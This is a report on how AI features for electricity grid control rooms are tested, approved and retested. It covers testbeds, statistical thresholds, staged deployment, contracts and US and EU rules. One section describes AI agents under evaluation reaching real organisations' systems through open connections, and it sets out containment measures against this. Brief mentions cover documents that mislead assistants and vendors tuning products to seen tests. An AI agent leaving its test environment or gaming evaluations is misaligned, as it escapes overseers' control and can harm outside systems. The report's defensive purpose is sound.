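Twenty successes at the level below the limit don't show that it is safe, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Limit discovery is mainly useful for deciding where to run more cases. The limit also applies only to the difficulty the testers varied, so an agent that copes with four outdated positions might fail when a single crew location is wrong.

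### STAISYS

Sandia National Laboratories, another US government laboratory, leads STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems), which is also part of AI-FORTS. The team will connect AI to emulated energy systems, simulate attacks on them, and design statistical experiments to measure the effects and their uncertainty, according to Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*. A related Sandia project, GANDALF, will use LLMs to look for anomalies in grid data and develop ways to quantify the LLMs' hallucinations.

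### Published results so far

These descriptions cover only purposes and functions. None of TAIGR, AMARANTH, Mjölnir, Stormbreaker and STAISYS appears to have public test results for an AI product, so it isn't yet possible to judge how well any of them finds faults.

In *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility*, Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues (2026) present EnerTEF, a European network of five main test sites with smaller satellite sites. Each site combines real equipment, such as buildings or substations, with digital twins, and the data stay with their owners. Sarmas and colleagues say that earlier European platforms such as ERIGrid 2.0 mostly validate electrical equipment and lack the software needed to train and test AI.

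In one EnerTEF trial, a controller ran the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of a municipal complex in Athens from June to August 2025. The complex used 63.4 per cent of its rooftop solar power on site, compared with 41.2 per cent under the old fixed schedule, and peak demand was 267 kW instead of 310 kW. The paper doesn't make clear whether the figures for the old schedule were measured at another time or simulated. EnerTEF's other published results concern a hydropower forecast, and neither trial involved a language model.

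### Four levels of realism

Testbeds differ in how much of the grid is real. *SCEPTRE*, a paper on Sandia's emulation platform, explains that engineers use models because it is difficult to experiment on infrastructure in service. In what Sandia calls an emulation, virtual computers run the real control software and communication protocols. A simulation only calculates the behaviour of the grid and, if engineers add them, of its communications.

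| Level | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The AI feature | Overloads and unsafe switching orders, over thousands of cases | Any fault that nobody put into the model |
| Emulated network | Also the control software and protocols | Lost commands, congested links, effects of an intrusion | Faults in physical devices |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Also some devices, such as relays or inverters | Slow or unexpected responses from those devices | Faults in equipment that is still simulated |
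| Full-scale test grid | Lines, transformers and devices | Interactions between equipment at real voltages | Other grid layouts, and emergencies too dangerous to create |

When an assistant sends an "open" command to a switch in a simple simulation, the switch opens immediately. In an emulation, the command passes through real protocol software and may be delayed by other traffic. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real switch controller may take two seconds to confirm that it has acted, and the assistant may resend the command or carry on as if the switch were open. On a full-scale grid, engineers can also measure how the voltage changes when the switch opens.

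INL's test grid operates at up to 138 kV, a transmission voltage. Each test there takes more preparation, and a wrong command can damage equipment, so the grid is best suited to a few cases that a feature has already passed in simulation. The National Laboratory of the Rockies combines several levels of testing in one facility, with emulated transmission and distribution grids, hardware-in-the-loop tests and full-scale systems. It also connects to a real cloud provider's infrastructure, which would be useful for testing products such as Siemens' Copilot, whose language model runs in the cloud.

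#### Sandia's voltage controller

Sandia tested one AI system at several of these levels. The system is a DERMS that keeps voltage steady by coordinating inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. It is an acting feature because it changes the inverters' settings itself. The Sandia Lab News article *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* reports that the team began with simulations, then connected the controller to commercial inverters and battery hardware while a simulator varied grid conditions. After those tests, the team moved to two field sites in Lubbock, Texas.

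Rachid Darbali-Zamora, a Sandia engineer, said that simulations "don't really capture" communication challenges. In the laboratory, the team could see whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed down. Engineers can add delays to a simulation, but they have to know when the delays occur and how long they last, and real equipment also produces delays that nobody expected. The article doesn't give the length of any delay or name a fault that only the hardware revealed, so it supports including hardware tests but doesn't show how much they add.

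At one field site, the team ran the controller for one full day and left it off for another. Voltage there is typically about 5 per cent above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. But voltage also depends on weather and demand, which differ from day to day. Running the controller on randomly chosen days over several weeks would give much stronger evidence.

### Noise from the testbed

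More realism can also make results harder to interpret, because a realistic testbed doesn't behave the same way in every run. Thorpe, Coffey and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, had this problem at Sandia in experiments that did not involve AI. They emulated a port's refuelling station and simulated a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) that disrupted the station's connection to the power grid. They varied two settings that controlled the timing of the attack and expected the station's resilience score to change smoothly with them, but found little or no relationship.

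The team had assumed that identical runs would give identical results. They later traced most of the variation to the worm, which spread in an unpredictable order and could infect the same machine repeatedly until the machine ran short of memory. This behavior affected the results much more than the two settings did. If an AI feature had been defending the station, an update to it could have looked like an improvement just because the worm spread more slowly in that run.

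Thorpe and colleagues now recommend starting with a noise study, in which testers repeat a run with every input fixed. The testers begin with the simplest version of the system and add one layer at a time, so they can attribute any new variation to the latest layer. In a second project, on a nine-bus grid, Thorpe and colleagues ran each of ten set-ups 16 times. The same simulated attack sometimes blocked a command to reduce demand and sometimes didn't. They decided to measure this variation rather than remove it. Smaller checks, with five to ten runs at a few chosen settings, also exposed several bugs.

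Testers have to separate the variation caused by an AI feature from the variation caused by the testbed, or they will attribute all of it to the feature. They can measure the testbed's variation by replacing the feature with a script that always issues the same correct switching order. Suppose the time to restore power then has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, which must come from the testbed. With the AI feature connected, the standard deviation rises to 5 minutes. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, so the feature's own standard deviation is √(5² − 4²) = 3 minutes.

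The choice of baseline also matters. In the nine-bus project, a physical fault and a cyberattack occurred together. The team first compared the results with an undisturbed grid, which mixed the effects of both. They then switched to a baseline with only the physical fault, which isolated the effect of the attack. Similarly, to test whether an assistant helps during a storm, the baseline should be a storm without the assistant, not a quiet day.

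The nine-bus results also had a point where a small change in the attack's timing moved the score from one extreme to the other. Simple statistical models trained on these results predicted new ones poorly. Limit discovery could have the same problem, because a feature that works with 10-second and 20-second delays may still fail at 15 seconds if the delay coincides with a particular command. Testers therefore need to use closely spaced levels around the times of important events.

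An emulation runs in real time, so repeat runs take a long time. Each run of the port experiment lasted an hour. At that rate, the 3,000 cases needed to show that fewer than 1 switching order in 1,000 is dangerous would take 125 days on one host computer, or just over six days on 20. Testers will usually have to run the large sets of cases in simulation and repeat a selection at the more realistic levels.

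### What the tests need to include

The failures described in earlier sections determine what a testbed has to cover. "Announced" in the table means the operator has described the function but published no results from it.

| Requirement | Reason | Testbed known to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, rare and emergency grid states | Operators most need help in unusual conditions, which have the fewest past examples | EnerTEF, with scripted line outages and sudden changes in load (announced) |
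| Missing, late and false data | A feature can reason correctly from a wrong reading | Sandia's hardware laboratory for late data; Mjölnir for manipulated data (announced) |
| The whole product, with its tools and permissions | The same model performs differently in different software | Stormbreaker for tools and instructions (announced); none known for permissions |
| Operators | Approval makes a feature safer only if people catch its errors | None known |
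| Loss of the AI service | The service may fail halfway through a task | Mjölnir for the model's behaviour during failures (announced); none known for the staff's |
| Hidden test cases | Vendors can tune a product to questions they have seen | None known |
| Recorded versions | The product may change after the test | EnerTEF for test scenarios (announced) |
| Repeat runs | Both the model and the testbed vary | Sandia's emulation platform, without AI; STAISYS (announced) |
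| Several AI features at once | Features that are safe alone may react together | None known |
| Containment | An agent may reach systems outside the test | None known |

No testbed is known to meet every requirement, and most of the entries are based on announcements. Some of the missing functions may exist but not be publicly described.

#### Missing data

Simulated data are often too clean. Stewart and colleagues point out that a zero in a SCADA field may mean that the sensor is offline. An assistant that reads it as a true zero could conclude that a line carries no power. Testers can give the assistant the same zero from a working sensor on a disconnected line and from an offline sensor on a line carrying power, along with the status information a real system would supply. The assistant should accept the first zero and question the second. A testbed needs to simulate sensor failures to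 include this test.

#### Operators and loss of the service

A shared testbed could recruit operators from several utilities, so that the result doesn't depend on one control room's habits.

Some of these tests should make the AI unavailable. Stewart and colleagues recommend that grid operations return smoothly to manual or conventional control if an AI application goes offline, and they warn that staff may lose the skills to do the work themselves. To test this, engineers can cut the connection to the AI after the third of seven switching steps and record how long the operator takes to notice, whether the screen shows which steps are complete, and whether the operator finishes the work safely. They should repeat the test with the AI responding very slowly, because an operator may wait longer for a slow answer than for one that clearly isn't coming.

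Tests should include both operators who have used the assistant for six months and operators who have never used it. If the regular users take longer to finish the task by hand, the utility needs to schedule practice without the assistant.

#### Hidden cases and recorded versions

The people running a testbed can publish a few sample cases to show vendors the format, while keeping the scored cases secret. They have to replace the secret cases regularly, since vendors learn something about them from every result. Participating utilities could supply new cases from their own incidents, after removing names and locations.

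The record of a test should identify the model, its instructions, the documents it could retrieve, its tools and settings, the grid scenario and the scoring program. If any of these is missing, testers can't tell whether a later difference in results comes from the product or the test. EnerTEF's distribution-grid site is designed to keep versioned scenarios and audit logs, and to package its digital twin so that other sites can run it. If a model runs in a vendor's cloud, testers can record the version name the vendor reports, but they can't confirm that the model hasn't changed. They can look for changes by rerunning a small, fixed set of cases each day of the test.

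#### Several features at once

The risks of AI that Stewart and colleagues list include synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage. For example, 200 battery controllers with the same model might all detect a low voltage and discharge at the same moment, pushing the voltage too high. Testing one controller alone would not reveal this problem. Stewart and colleagues also cite a RAND study which found that decisions can become misaligned when some grid operators have AI assistance and others don't. A shared testbed is better suited to studying such effects than a single utility because it can connect products from several vendors to the same simulated grid.

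### Keeping agents inside the test

In 2026, some AI agents under evaluation reached the systems of real organisations. This can happen even if nobody instructs the agent to leave the test. If its task is to find a route into a simulated substation and the testers have left an internet connection open, it may try that connection as a possible route.

Grid testbeds have several weak points in containment. A network copied from a utility may still contain real addresses and passwords. Device suppliers may have remote access for maintenance. A product whose model runs in the cloud stops working if testers cut off every outside connection, so the most realistic test of such a product is also one of the hardest to contain.

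Testers should replace every real address and password before the test and, if the product allows it, isolate the agent's network from outside networks. For a cloud model, they can set up a relay that passes only requests to the model and its replies. They also have to switch off any tools that run on the vendor's servers, such as web search, because the relay can't control what those tools contact.

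They then need to test the containment. Before connecting the agent, they can run a script that tries every available route to contact a harmless outside machine they own. If the script reaches it, they postpone the agent's test. Even specialists can build something different from what they planned, as the faulty router in AISI's test network shows.

During the run, a monitor that the agent can't change should cut the connection at the first unexpected contact, since a person may react too slowly. The testbed operator also needs to decide in advance who will warn an outside organisation if something reaches its systems. If the testbed uses real equipment, independent relays must also be able to disconnect the power when the agent sends a damaging command.

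Containment is particularly important for Stormbreaker because its users can also examine how an attacker might use AI. The Department of Energy's announcement doesn't describe how Stormbreaker is contained. The operators may have good security reasons not to publish the details, but they could publish the results of an independent inspection.

### Who gets to see the results

A vendor that submits a product to a shared testbed will want some control over what is published. The results may reveal how the product works, and a bad score can keep circulating long after the vendor has fixed the fault. Security is another reason to limit publication, because a report explaining exactly how a document misled an assistant would help an attacker do the same at every utility that uses that assistant.

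Small utilities have little to judge AI features by except vendors' untested claims, such as those collected in Idaho National Laboratory's *A.I. Analyses*. A single published score isn't much more useful. ExecutiveGov reports that C2E2, a Sandia project, achieved 95 per cent accuracy in detecting and locating cyber threats, but it gives no false-alarm rate. Without that rate, a utility can't estimate how many alarms its staff would have to investigate.

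EnerTEF's hydropower forecast shows what readers can learn when the figures are public. Sarmas and colleagues forecast the daily output of a 108 MW plant in northern Greece with and without weather data, and compared both forecasts with two simple rules. RMSE (root mean squared error) measures the typical size of a forecast's errors, giving extra weight to large ones. R² is the share of the variation in output that a forecast explains, so higher is better.

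| Forecast | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Model with weather data | 252 MWh | 0.19 |
| Model without weather data | 245 MWh | 0.24 |
| Same value as a week earlier | 245 MWh | 0.24 |
| Same value as the last one known | 150 MWh | −1.98 |

According to the paper's text, weather data improved the forecast, but the table shows a slightly larger error when weather data was included. The model without weather data did no better than repeating last week's value. The RMSE and R² in the bottom row are also inconsistent. On the same data, R² equals 1 − RMSE²/*V*, where *V* is the variance of the actual output, so the forecast with the smallest RMSE must have the highest R². The other rows imply a *V* of about 78,700, which would give the bottom forecast an R² of about 0.71. At least one of the bottom row's two figures must therefore be wrong or come from different data. Outsiders could not have found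 these problems if EnerTEF had published only a certificate for the forecast.

Testbeds can resolve most of the conflict by publishing some kinds of information and keeping others confidential. They can publish the product's version and configuration, the test date, the number and type of cases, and the number of failures of each type, with its uncertainty. A dispatcher who relies on an assistant's summaries needs to know that it omitted a planned outage from 4 of 200, and attackers gain little from learning this. The exact text of a successful attack, the layout of a utility's network and the hidden test cases should stay confidential.

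Security flaws need a third arrangement, in which the testbed would tell the vendor first, then the utilities that use the product, and publish a general description after a fixed period. Without that deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. Vendors should also be able to submit a corrected version for a new test, with both results kept on record.

### Voluntary or required tests

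TAIGR's voluntary approach has practical advantages while the methods are still new. Testers need vendors' help to install a product properly and understand its logs, and vendors who volunteer are more likely to provide it. At INL's workshop, an engineer from the supplier Aveva asked for more supplier input in future research. Huffman also reports interest from the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric companies, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards.

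Vendors who expect a bad result can stay away from a voluntary testbed, so the published scores may make the market look safer than it is. Vendors can also try repeatedly and report only a success. A product with a 50 per cent chance of passing a test has a 97 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The testbed can prevent this selective reporting by registering each attempt in advance and publishing every outcome. Vendors could still choose not to enter.

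Compulsory testing would bring in reluctant vendors, but it would need an agreed pass mark, enough testbeds to avoid long queues, and a way for small suppliers to pay. EnerTEF plans to charge by use, with trial credits, a spending cap for each experiment and discounts for smaller organisations. Stewart and colleagues expect standards and regulation to lag behind AI adoption, so a fixed compulsory test could soon be out of date. The conditions a testbed can set for its participants are separate from any legal duty to test.

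The American testbeds have not published any results yet, so it would be premature to require every product to pass at one of them before it can be sold. The case for requiring independent tests is stronger for features that act on equipment directly, because an error can reach the equipment before anyone sees it. For advisory features, utilities could start by writing test requirements into their purchasing contracts. A single cooperative has little influence over a large vendor, but a few dozen buying together could ask for a registered test of the exact version on offer and for the full report.

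## Deciding that a feature may be deployed, and retesting it after changes

A utility decides whether to deploy an AI feature by comparing its test results with limits set before the tests. If staff choose the limits afterwards, they can usually justify whatever score the feature got. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, INL's guide for utilities considering AI, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) treat missing success criteria as a red flag. They also ask for measurements of current performance, without which nobody can tell whether the feature improved anything.

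### The decision record

Suppose a large utility wants an assistant to draft switching orders for planned maintenance, about 200 a day. The record of its decision could look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Drafts orders for planned work, which a dispatcher approves. Staff may not use it during storms. |
| Forbidden outcomes | The assistant sends a command itself, or an order that energises a section with a crew on it passes every check |
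| Threshold | Fewer than 1 dangerous draft in 10,000 |
| Evidence | 30,000 simulated orders, tests with dispatchers and planted errors, misuse tests |
| Remaining risk | The network map may be wrong, and the power-flow check uses the same map |
| Person who accepts it | The head of grid operations, by name, for 12 months |

The evidence can support deployment only for the stated use. Tests on planned work provide little evidence of how the assistant would perform in a storm, so using it in one needs a separate decision. Forbidden outcomes must be reported separately because a good average could hide them.

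The person who accepts the remaining risk must be able to refuse, and preferably should not be the manager whose project depends on approval. Jones and colleagues list unclear ownership of risk as another red flag.

Their workbook also turns INL's consequence rating into a score from 9 to 45, which fits nine criteria each scored from 1 to 5. If evaluators add the scores, a feature that could kill someone but is harmless by the other eight criteria gets only 13. A utility should therefore also look at the highest single score.

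EPRI is developing a standard record of this kind, the AI System Risk File. Under EPRI's *SAFERai.power*, the vendor provides evidence about the product, and the utility separately provides evidence about its own permissions, connections, training and procedures. This separation is useful because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular installation. More than 25 organisations, including NERC and several large utilities, have joined the initiative as founding members, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. EPRI plans to release the full toolkit in 2028, so utilities buying features now need their own version.

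### How many trials a threshold needs

The earlier rule that *n* trials without a failure put the failure rate below roughly 3/*n* comes from the chance of passing every trial. If a feature has a probability *p* of failing each independent trial, its chance of passing all *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A feature with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing 300 trials, so engineers who see no failures in 300 trials can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

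| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Failures at that rate, with 200 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 every 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 every 50 days |

Two dangerous drafts a day add up to 730 a year. If dispatchers catch 80 per cent of them, they still approve 146. If only 1 in 10,000 drafts were dangerous, dispatchers with the same catch rate would approve one or two dangerous drafts a year.

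A simulator that takes ten seconds to grade each trial would finish 30,000 trials in about three and a half days, while an engineer who spends two minutes on each would need 1,000 hours. Very low error rates are therefore practical to demonstrate only where software can do the grading.

As an example of a criterion for moving to automatic control, Stewart and colleagues give a pilot in which the AI's recommendations are correct 99 per cent of the time. Such a criterion should also specify the number of trials. If a pilot has three errors in 300 recommendations, the observed success rate is 99 per cent, but the true error rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about five errors a day if the feature is used 200 times a day. Even a true success rate of 99 per cent would be far too low for a feature that operates switches.

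A test that allows no failures also rejects many good features. A feature that fails once in 500 uses has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Engineers can instead run 628 trials and allow two failures, which gives the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent and passes the good feature about 87 per cent of the time. They have to choose both numbers in advance, because adding trials after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence meaningless. If the vendor fixes a fault, they restart the count with new cases, since rerunning the old ones mainly shows that the vendor fixed those.

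#### Similar cases and deliberate attacks

Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 outages, each described in ten slightly different ways. An assistant that misunderstands one outage will probably get most of its ten versions wrong, so the trials are not independent. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of versions of each case and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and passing them all shows only that the failure rate is below roughly 5.5 per cent. If all ten versions always succeed or fail together, there are effectively 30 trials. Engineers should therefore add different outages, grid states and equipment before they add more wordings.

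As with hidden triggers, random trials reveal little about deliberate attacks, because the attacker chooses the input. The record of attack testing should describe which methods the testers tried, how long they spent, and which limits outside the model blocked the forbidden actions when a script attempted every one.

### From offline tests to wider use

Stewart and colleagues recommend starting small. The AI first runs alongside human decision-making for some months, then makes recommendations that people approve. Only after it meets clear criteria does it act by itself in specific functions. For the switching assistant, which never acts by itself, the stages could be:

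| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The assistant works on past and simulated cases, with no link to the grid | It meets every threshold | Any forbidden outcome |
| Shadow operation | It uses live data, and engineers record drafts that dispatchers don't see | Its error rate stays within the limit, and staff have rehearsed working without it | Live data are missing or late more often than in the tests |
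| Limited use | A few trained dispatchers use it in one district | Dispatchers catch enough of the planted errors, and the error rate stays within the limit | Any forbidden outcome, or too many errors |
| Wider use | The utility adds one district at a time | The previous district stays within the limits | The same, or a change that nobody has tested |

Shadow operation reveals problems with real data that a simulation may leave out. At 200 drafts a day, collecting 30,000 takes 150 days. Even that many drafts may include few rare events, so engineers still need to simulate some.

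Agreement with the dispatchers is a poor measure of success at this stage, because the dispatcher may be wrong or both orders may be safe. When the orders differ, engineers should run both in a simulator. Shadow operation also can't show how people respond to bad advice, since nobody sees the advice. The utility learns this first from tests with dispatchers and then from limited use.

The stopping rule needs a number too. Suppose a less critical feature, such as one that drafts outage summaries, has a permitted error rate of 1 per cent. If it is used 200 times a day, that allows an average of two errors a day. At that rate, seven or more errors would occur by chance on fewer than one day in 200, so seven in a day is a reasonable threshold for switching the feature off and investigating. The dispatcher on shift should be able to switch it off without asking permission, but restarting it should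 require approval from the person named in the record.

### INL's engineering controls

An off-switch is the minimum for every AI system, according to Stewart and colleagues, who compare the handover to an aircraft autopilot returning control to the pilots. Their other controls also limit the damage from a bad output:

- The system falls back to a person or a conservative fixed rule when an output is outside normal bounds or the model's confidence is low.
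- A separate "watchdog" monitors the AI's input data and processing time and raises an alarm if they look wrong.
- Models of different designs, or the older control system, provide a backup so that no critical function depends on a single AI.
- A rule-based checker catches a recommendation that would break a grid limit.

A language model can state a wrong answer confidently, so a control triggered only by low confidence may miss the error. A watchdog that monitors data and response time won't detect a false answer if both are normal. A second language model may make the same mistake as the first if both were trained on similar text. Engineers therefore need to test each control separately, for example by giving the checker an order that would overload a line.

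Stewart and colleagues suggest that utilities can relax these checks as trust grows. Relaxing a fast check on safety limits is questionable, because months without an accident may only mean that the check worked.

The fallback has to be usable when the AI fails. If the utility has stopped updating its older outage-prediction software, switching off the AI leaves dispatchers with an outdated map. Rehearsals of an AI failure should use the fallback in its current state, on a realistic busy shift.

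#### Six places to run a model

INL also pairs six deployment options with levels of consequence. The last column adds what each option means for retesting.

| Option | Where the model runs | INL's consequence level | What retesting has to allow for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | Outside provider | Low | The provider may change the model |
| Hybrid cloud | Outside provider, with data at the utility | Moderate | The same, plus faults in the link |
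| Private cloud | Data centre that the utility or vendor controls | Medium to high | Depends on who controls updates |
| On-premises | The utility's own site | Moderate to high | The utility can test before it installs an update |
| Edge | Field devices such as those in substations | High | A small model on the device may behave differently from the full one |
| Federated | Several linked locations | High, real-time | Different sites may run different versions |

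Where a model runs affects delay, data protection and control over updates, but not the accuracy of its answers. The same model still hallucinates on the utility's own server, so an on-premises installation also needs accuracy tests.

### Changes that require a new test

Approval applies to the version and surroundings that engineers tested. Six kinds of change can make the earlier results unreliable:

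| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor installs a newer language model | Everything, including resistance to attacks |
| Prompt (standing instructions) | A developer adds "always give a recommendation" | Accuracy, and whether it still declines when data are missing |
| Documents | The utility revises an isolation procedure | Questions whose answers changed, and a sample of the others |
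| Tools | A solver update reverses the sign used for power flow | Choice of tool and reading of results |
| Permissions | A read-only assistant gains access to switches | Everything, with a new decision |
| Grid | A solar farm connects to a feeder | Cases that involve the changed part of the network |

EPRI calls autonomy "a governed capability, not a feature toggle". Giving an AI feature new permissions changes the possible harm more than most software updates do, even though vendors may present the change as a setting.

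Changes to documents also matter when software turns procedures into rules. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an assistant refused to open a disconnector because a circuit breaker had to open first. The rule came from the utility's operating procedure, and no software engineer had coded it by hand. If the utility revises that procedure, someone has to check that the rule still exists and is correct.

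A vendor can update a cloud model without the utility changing anything. NERC's CIP-010 standard requires utilities to record a baseline configuration for the systems it covers and to control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that such an update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing this baseline, so the utility's change process may never detect it. Ampyx Cyber sells consulting services in this area, but the problem follows from how cloud products work.

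A small set of fixed questions, run daily as suggested for testbeds, can reveal such changes. The set might contain 50 questions that the approved version answered correctly in many repeated runs. If an update makes the feature fail on 5 per cent of such questions, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the set is 92 per cent, assuming failures are independent. This gives early warning but can't replace the full test.

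Small changes also add up. A utility might make 20 document edits in a year and reasonably judge each one too minor for a full test. Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or revalidating a model perhaps every year, or after major system changes.

### What a buyer should put in the contract

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with seven partner agencies, advise infrastructure owners to negotiate vendor transparency into their contracts. Their recommendations of December 2025 cover these terms:

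- The vendor explains which AI features the product contains and where the models come from and run. It also supplies a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components.
- The vendor tells customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- The contract sets out how the vendor may use, store and transmit the utility's data, including whether it may train models on them.
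- The utility can disable AI features under agreed conditions.

The agencies also advise asking whether the product can run on site or without a constant internet connection.

A buyer who wants to retest a product needs further contract terms. These should require the vendor to give notice of every model or prompt change, provide an isolated copy of the new version, and keep the old version available while the buyer tests. The vendor should also supply logs that record the model version, retrieved documents and tool calls for each answer. The rest of the product must keep working with the AI switched off, so that the buyer can practically use its right to disable the AI.

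A cloud provider can't support every old model indefinitely, so an overlap of perhaps 90 days between the old and new models would be a reasonable compromise. Security fixes may need a faster process, such as switching the feature off until a short test is complete.

### The December 2025 guidance

The same agencies recommend a testing order much like the stages above. Engineers start on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations let them try many versions quickly. They then use more realistic systems, including hardware-in-the-loop setups. They move the AI to production, where testing continues, only after they have tested it enough elsewhere.

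The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice. They want utilities to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to add AI failures to their safety and incident-response procedures. They also recommend sending data out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI has no persistent access to the network.

They take a stricter position on language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because they can fabricate answers. Using an assistant to find a procedure can be compatible with this advice, but using one to decide whether a line is safe to touch is not. A dispatcher who approves the assistant's drafts without checking them has in practice left the decision to the model.

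The guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment sets numerical targets for benefits, such as 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, but none for errors. It requires only "reliable" detection and "rare" false alarms, and the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. A utility that copied this example could approve a system without deciding how many failures the system may miss. Elsewhere, the agencies recommend that owners understand the expected false positives and false negatives, so the record should give a limit for each.

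The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duty.

### Binding duties and advice

#### NERC and other US rules

NERC writes reliability standards for the North American bulk power system, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them in the United States. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cybersecurity. No NERC standard appears to set a maximum error rate for an AI feature, but Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) explains that a system with access to protected grid equipment must meet existing requirements for access control, change management and vulnerability assessment. Most local distribution equipment is outside the CIP standards, so a cooperative's outage assistant may not have to meet any of these requirements.

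Auditors have begun to look at AI tools. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC staff raised the issue of AI tools' access under CIP-004-7, the standard on personnel and access. The consultancy's later article, *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, interprets the audit report as a warning that tools can gain capabilities nobody has reviewed. An update that lets an assistant search a new database may therefore require a new access approval as well as a new test.

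NERC is drafting the CIP-100 series to make cloud services usable and auditable under the CIP standards. The series had not been adopted by August 2026 and created no compliance obligations, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026). AI is also one of many security concerns for the sector. In a survey for NERC's 2026 plan for the CIP standards, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th and supply-chain risks ranked first, as slides in Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (2026) show.

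Two other developments concern data centres and energy trading, though they are easy to mistake for rules on control-room AI. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards for "computational loads", according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). The standards concern data centres as users of electricity. In November, FERC's enforcement staff published advice on AI in energy trading. According to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), the staff recommend but do not require regular back-testing, which means running a strategy on past data. They also say that relying on AI is no defence against a charge of violating the binding ban on market manipulation.

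State regulators had issued no formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026, Mondaq reports. Only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry.

#### NIST and industrial standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Both INL and the December 2025 guidance refer utilities to it. The framework is useful for organising a record, but it sets no pass mark for a grid feature, so each utility has to choose its own thresholds.

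Industrial standards become binding when a law, regulator or contract requires them. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems, and IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions. For a safety function used only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, level 2 of IEC 61508 requires an average probability of failure below 1 in 100 each time the function is needed, and level 3 requires one below 1 in 1,000. Passing 3,000 trials would not by itself qualify a language model for level 3, because the standard also requires a controlled design process and evidence about hardware and software faults. CISA and its partners point out that AI systems may not meet such standards and that current AI standards mostly suit office IT.

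#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. This probably includes a system that disconnects equipment to protect people, but not a control-room chatbot that searches training manuals. A switching assistant could be borderline, depending on its stated purpose.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but the Act doesn't set the threshold values. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to competent people and monitor the systems in operation.

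These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, a European utility that wants such evidence has to ask for it in the contract, although other safety and cybersecurity laws still apply.

| Document | Status for a utility |
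|---|---|
| NERC CIP standards | Binding for covered systems, without a limit on AI errors |
| Draft CIP-100 series | No duties as of August 2026 |
| Guidance by CISA and partners | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 | Binding where a law, regulator or contract requires them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law, but these duties apply only from December 2027 |

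### Should testing be compulsory?

A strong argument for compulsory testing is that the utility choosing a feature doesn't bear all the harm if it fails. A bad action on one part of an interconnected grid can affect neighbouring utilities, whose customers had no say in the choice. Stewart and colleagues also warn that it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, AI vendor, utility or operator is liable. A vendor that expects someone else to pay has less reason to test thoroughly.

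Fixed rules, like a fixed testbed exam, could fall behind the technology. They could also delay useful tools. For example, a rule that delayed a good fault-location tool by two years could mean longer power outages for customers during that time.

In a column based on interviews with executives at GlobalLogic and Hitachi Energy, which sell AI systems to the industry, Knuckey proposes that reliable AI must give the same answer to the same question every time. This would make tests easier to repeat, but a feature could comply by always naming the same wrong switch, and might fail because it worded a correct warning in two different ways. She also proposes that AI must be able to say it doesn't know and that operators must be able to trace its answers to their sources. These two requirements are closer to what makes an answer safe to use.

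Regulators can avoid much of this problem by requiring a process without fixing most of the numbers. Utilities would have to state the feature's intended use, set thresholds before testing, keep the evidence, name the person responsible, and retest after changes. The EU's requirement that thresholds be defined in advance is a partial example. Process requirements would remain useful through changes in technology better than a list of approved models or a fixed benchmark score.

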